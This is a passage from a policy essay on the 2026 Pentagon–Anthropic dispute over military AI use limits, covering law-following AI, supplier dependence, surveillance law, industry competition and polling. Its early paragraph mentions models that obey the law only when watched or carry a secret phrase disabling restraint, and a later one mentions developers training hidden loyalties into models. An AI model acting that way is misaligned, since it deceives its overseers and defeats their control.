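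Hegseth should in principle find such a model acceptable. He demanded access "for every LAWFUL purpose" in a post quoted in The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash*, and a model that followed the law perfectly would refuse no lawful use. But real models would make mistakes, and someone would still have to decide what the law means. Presidents claim authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If the model had to follow government lawyers' opinions, it would rarely refuse in the cases that most worry supporters of such models. If it didn't, a model trained by a private company would overrule those lawyers. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list this constitutional question as unsolved, and acknowledge that a model might obey the law only while people are watching, or might have a secret phrase that turns off the restraint.

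The proposal is also ahead of most current military practice. The scholars have in mind agents that can do any computer work as well as a human expert, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* reports that people still debate what counts as an agent. In Maven, Claude reportedly ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for people to approve. If Claude had been trained to refuse, the officer would have lacked a document but could still have ordered the strike. Such a refusal would matter much more if the model could use a weapon without an officer's approval.

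### Dependence on private technology

All of these arguments assume that the military buys its AI from private companies. Toh and Mullins think this dependence is the deeper problem, and they trace it back well before AI. During the Second World War, government planners dictated the terms on which industry made weapons. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly handed technology development to contractors and lost much of its own ability to build and maintain systems. After the Cold War, defense companies merged into a few dominant firms, but costs did not fall. On their account, Hegseth could remove every use restriction from every contract and still depend on companies for the models and data systems behind his decisions.

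Companies also influence the military in ways their contracts don't mention. Toh and Ayoub found that industry leaders are increasingly involved in policy on how the military buys, tests and oversees technologies in which they have a financial stake. They also question whether the Pentagon can get enough data from suppliers' proprietary systems to monitor them properly. A firm that accepts all lawful uses may therefore influence military decisions more than one that openly refuses two uses.

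Some who want fewer limits on the military also want it to depend less on suppliers. An opinion article in Fox News compares military AI with the Manhattan Project and urges the government to own its core algorithms instead of leasing them. But the Manhattan Project was secret even from most of Congress. If the government built its own models in the same way, no supplier could switch them off, and no outside engineer could object to their use. A small group of officials might then have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Toh and Mullins's proposal partly avoids this problem because it aims for democratic control, but it still works only if lawmakers can find out what the government has built.

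### Refusing a use and commanding an operation

Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell repeated the first point that week, but he also said the department had "no interest" in either banned use, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*.

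Commanding means making someone act, whereas a supplier can only withhold help. If workers at a shell factory go on strike, gunners may have to stop firing, but the strikers have not given them an order. A wartime government would still worry, because its dependence on the factory gives the workers influence over the battle. It could stockpile shells, find another factory or pass a law. The Pentagon had similar choices with Claude, and none of them required showing that Anthropic wanted to run the war.

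The distinction no longer holds if a company approves or rejects exceptions during an operation, as Michael said Anthropic had offered to do. A supplier that wants to stay out of command should state its limits in advance, offer no exceptions in real time, and help the customer find another tool for the work it excludes.

### Where "lawful" falls short

A limit that allows every lawful use protects people only as much as the law does. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) notes that few laws limit what the government can do with AI, so a use can be very unpopular and still legal. Amodei's main example is bulk analysis of purchased data, which was already legal but, he told CBS, "was just never useful before the era of AI".

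The cost of labor used to limit some surveillance that the law did not forbid. If an analyst needs an hour to reconstruct one person's movements, a search of 200,000 people takes 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 analysts. Few agencies would spend that much on people they had no reason to suspect, so Congress had less need to forbid such searches. A model could do the same work in days at low cost, which would remove that limit without any change in the law.

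Michael thinks the existing surveillance laws are "robust" because they have been through the democratic process. He could add that legislators sometimes leave a gap in the law deliberately. In April 2024, the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, and the Senate did not pass it. A company whose contract forbids searching such data could be imposing a rule that Congress considered and did not adopt. But a bill's failure in one chamber is weak evidence that the public has consented to the practice. "Lawful" is a better standard for air strikes, for which there is long-established law and a staff of military lawyers, than for bulk analysis of purchased data.

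### What competition does to one company's limit

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought in February that Anthropic had limited bargaining power because Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept all lawful uses (Fortune, 2026). The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter saw the same pressure, writing that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (HCAMag, *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*).

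Suppose two developers would each prefer that neither supply a model for a particular military use. If one refuses alone, it loses the contract and the military gets a model anyway, so each has a reason to sign first. The employees hoped to change this by letting everyone see the others' positions. Executives would have more trouble coordinating, because an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could break antitrust law. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

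Companies keep some influence despite competition. A Defense Department official told Axios that the problem with Anthropic was that "they are that good", and Amodei said military officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months or longer. Companies also compete for customers and staff who may want limits. Tillipman notes that a boycott of ChatGPT helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store, and OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms within days.

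The limits Amodei defends can protect Americans from mass surveillance only if no other provider will do it, and in that case they constrain the government. This weakens his defence, which presents the limits both as a protection against surveillance and as harmless to the military because there are other providers. A single company's refusal is most useful as a delay and a public warning, and it protects people for longer only if a legislature or several competitors adopt similar limits.

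### Whether removing company limits makes abuse more likely

Two powers are at stake when the government removes a company's limits. One is the supplier's technical power to change or disable a system. Davidson and colleagues include the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup, and a developer is well placed to train a hidden loyalty into a model. NSPM-11's ban on unapproved changes would make that somewhat harder, so removing the supplier's power reduces one risk of abuse.

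One limit on military AI is a supplier's power to refuse certain uses openly. When the government removes that power, fewer people outside the executive can object. The administration has also loosened its internal rules. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, explains that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. EPIC found no comparable framework for protecting rights in the new memorandum.

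Officials could answer that an executive determined to break the law would ignore a contract too. That is probably true, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude anyway. The more likely abuse is that an official finds a legal argument for watching a group of Americans and nobody involved has a reason to object. A written ban would give a cautious analyst or government lawyer such a reason. Removing it therefore seems to raise the risk of abuse, though by less than Anthropic's supporters suggest. Replacing the analyst with an obedient AI agent would raise the risk much more.

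### What the public thinks

Three American polls covered these questions during the dispute. Morning Consult conducted *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation. The latter group campaigns for AI safeguards, and two of its leaders had asked Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation, according to Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The third poll was Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

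| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, February 25 | 1,976 adults | May companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | May restrict: 53%. Full access: 29% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 6–8 | 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons? | Negotiate limits or safeguards: 41%. Require the company to allow them: 12%. Ban it from doing business in the US: 16%. Not sure: 31% |
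| Change Research, March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes? | Company decides: 42%. Compromise: 23%. Military may use it anyway: 17% |

When the polls offered a compromise, few respondents in any of them wanted to force a company to give way, but support for the company's right to decide also fell below half. The wording of Change Research's question on the dispute itself probably helped Anthropic. Change Research told voters that the company's rules were meant "to prevent misuse" and that Hegseth wanted support "without conditions". Voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 47% to 31%, though Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

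Military families, the closest these polls came to service members, preferred Anthropic by 44% to 35%. In Morning Consult's poll, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

Public opinion on human control is firmer but still depends on how the question is asked. In the Morning Consult poll, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% were in favour, but views changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them (Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025)).

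In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. They asked about six military uses of AI that varied in whether they were lethal and how much the machine did alone. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Overall support for the six uses depended most on whether people thought AI in general was beneficial, and next on how hawkish they were. Moral opposition to machines that kill mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force.

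Americans are also wary of everyone who might set the limits. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, only about 27% said they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abuse. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most to make decisions about AI, 14% chose the military and 14% chose AI companies. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, and 25% weren't sure whom to trust.
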